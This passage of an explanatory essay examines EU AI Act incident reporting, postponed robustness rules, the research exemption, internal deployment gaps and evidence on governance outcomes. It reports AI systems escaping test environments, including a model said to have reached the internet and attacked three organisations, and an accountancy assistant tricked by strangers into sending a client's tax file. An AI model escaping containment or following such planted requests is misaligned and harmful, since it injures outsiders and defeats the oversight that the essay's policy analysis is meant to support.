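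The accountancy leak would therefore fall mainly under data protection law. If the practice is in the EU and its client is an individual, the General Data Protection Regulation as adopted normally requires it to notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering the leak. The requirement applies whether an employee or an AI system sent the file.

The Act's robustness rules for high-risk systems cover errors and faults that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems, as well as attacks such as poisoned training data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

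| Duty | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Robustness and cybersecurity in listed uses, such as recruitment | Mainly integrators, as providers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in certain regulated products | Mainly manufacturers and integrators | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
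| Monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents | Providers | 2 August 2026, not formally postponed |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 September 2026, as adopted |

The monitoring and incident duties in the fourth row are in Articles 72 and 73, outside the postponed sections. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is hard to see what the two articles can cover before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which also suggests that it expects the plans to matter later.

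The rules will also exempt systems already on sale when they begin, such as a CV screener, unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to context-dependent weaknesses, because a system can become dangerous without any change to its design. Its effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new permission or a new underlying model as a significant change.

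Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has at most 15 days to report, or 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). It can send an incomplete report first. The European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template almost a year before the article's starting date (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

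The time limit can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If an employer notices a serious incident on 1 March but tells the CV screener's provider on 12 March, the provider may have only four days left. The contract should therefore require the employer to tell the provider immediately.

The provider must also tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This is another reason to save the configuration before changing it. Blocking a dangerous action from outside the system, for example at the mail server, should be less of a problem under this rule.

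Article 73 applies only to incidents that lead to harm. A provider that finds a dangerous weakness before it harms anyone must correct it under other rules, but has no serious incident to report. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar limit. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, but for vulnerabilities this duty begins only when an attacker is actively exploiting one. The integrator might have had to report the weakness if a thief had used it to trick the accountancy assistant into sending the file, but probably not if the same weakness had led the assistant to send the file to the confused bookkeeper.

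Incident reports about products built on the same model can also go to different authorities. Under the European Union's amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and receives serious incident reports about the high-risk ones. Reports about another company's product built on the same model go to national authorities, which must notify the Commission immediately. The Commission could then notice that several products share a weakness, if the reports identify the model and configuration clearly enough.

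### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first real test of these powers concerns the escapes of summer 2026. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported that these could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing both companies' replies. OpenAI's case concerns the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

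According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office made the requests after reportedly finding that the documents both companies had handed over voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the European Commission also convened its panel of scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

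If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first has to show that the Act applies. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the central question is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

The AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption remains in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but this second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

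The companies have a reasonable argument under the second exemption, since both incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that exception was presumably written for tests deliberately run in the real world. A model that breaks out of a closed environment has affected the real world, but nobody planned a real-world test.

The Commission's best argument may be the wording of developers' duties. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A developer would also find it harder to rely on the second exemption for a model it tested after putting it on sale. A company can still reply that the duty applies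 to models on the market, and so not to a model it has never released.

A decision against the companies could affect researchers elsewhere. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers outside the exemptions must follow the same rules as companies such as Google and Anthropic, even if they work outside the EU. It mentions fines of up to €35 million, although that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI. Article 55 seems less of a concern, because few university groups train and supply models capable enough to fall under it.

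### Systems used only inside a company

The research exemption is part of a wider problem with models that a developer uses but does not sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often run such models with fewer safeguards and more access than the models their customers get. An internal agent may be able to change code or start training runs, and staff may use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests.

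They compared how four sets of rules, as of January 2026, treat internal use:

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | What a regulator may not see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Detailed model reports are due when a model goes on the market, while internal systems mainly have a general safety framework |
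| California's SB 53, a state law | Covered, but terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Developers send risk summaries without the underlying test data |
| New York's RAISE Act, a state law | Covered, with similarly undefined terms | Developers register, but do not list their internal systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill | Enforcement applies only to outside release | Regulators could demand code and weights, but would need to know which company to ask |

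Both state laws require quarterly summaries of internal use. If a company changes an internal agent's tools or instructions every working day, it will use about 65 configurations between summaries. Neither law defines which changes require an earlier update. Under the EU rules, developers must reassess a model after a "material" change, but they decide for themselves which changes are material.

Regulators also get less outside information about a developer's internal AI systems. Customers complain about released models and researchers test them, but for an internal system the regulator mostly depends on the developer to volunteer information. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because a regulator needs information to begin oversight but needs oversight to compel the information. Incident-reporting rules help only partly. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and New York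 gives them 72 hours, but a company cannot report an incident that its own monitoring has missed.

US nuclear inspectors work on site at plants and see monitoring data as it arrives. The comparison supports giving inspectors access to AI systems before release, though inspecting an AI company would be harder in one respect, because a reactor's design changes slowly while a company can give an agent a new tool in minutes. Inspectors would need continuing access to logs and a list of the agents' permissions, much like the inventory the company itself needs.

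Internal research may warrant lighter rules, because developers have to study dangerous behaviour before release and requiring a filing for every experiment could discourage useful tests. That argument is much weaker for an agent that writes production code every day. The Hugging Face breach also shows that an experiment can harm outsiders, so it may be better to base regulation on access to the internet and real systems than on whether a company calls the work research.

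### Whether governance reduces harm

Most evidence on AI governance measures whether organisations have adopted it. In a 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. Respondents are probably more interested in the subject than most, and "working on" can mean anything from a single meeting to a full inventory.

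A New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. The low numbers are still a reason to be wary of rules whose scope each company interprets for itself, as with "extensive" internal use in California.

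Muhammad and colleagues cite studies in logistics and clinical settings that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. But a better reputation does not necessarily mean fewer injuries or leaks, and companies that seek certification may already be more careful than others.

An outcome study would compare how much harm occurs with and without a rule. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) did this for US laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. They could make the comparison because states adopted the laws at different times, and they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. This modest effect is evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm. A similar study of AI rules would need consistent counts of incidents across many organisations, but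 developers do not yet agree on what an incident is.

### The paperwork objection

Critics of AI governance argue that it produces documents instead of safer systems. They say staff fill in risk registers that nobody reads, which takes time away from testing and repairs. EU lawmakers have accepted part of this criticism. Their amendments describe compliance as more burdensome than expected and drop a mandatory template for monitoring plans. The lawmakers also promise not to reduce protection, but they delay the rules for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, which reduces protection during that time if the rules would have worked.

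Surgical checklists illustrate both sides of the dispute. In a study led by Alex Haynes (2009), deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a short safety checklist. When Ontario later introduced checklists across the province, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Ontario hospitals had reported very high compliance, but a team can tick every box without having the conversation the list is supposed to start. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the first study had no separate comparison group and Ontario started with a lower death rate.

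The best reply to the objection is to keep only records that somebody needs for a decision. An integrator that records its customers' settings can find the 40 it has to warn, whereas a risk register that affects nobody's choices makes nobody safer. For the accountancy practice, the useful paperwork might fit on two pages: an inventory entry for the assistant, and a statement that the partners sign before allowing it to send mail unchecked. Whoever wrote that statement would have had to notice that strangers could send requests to an assistant with access to every client's tax file.
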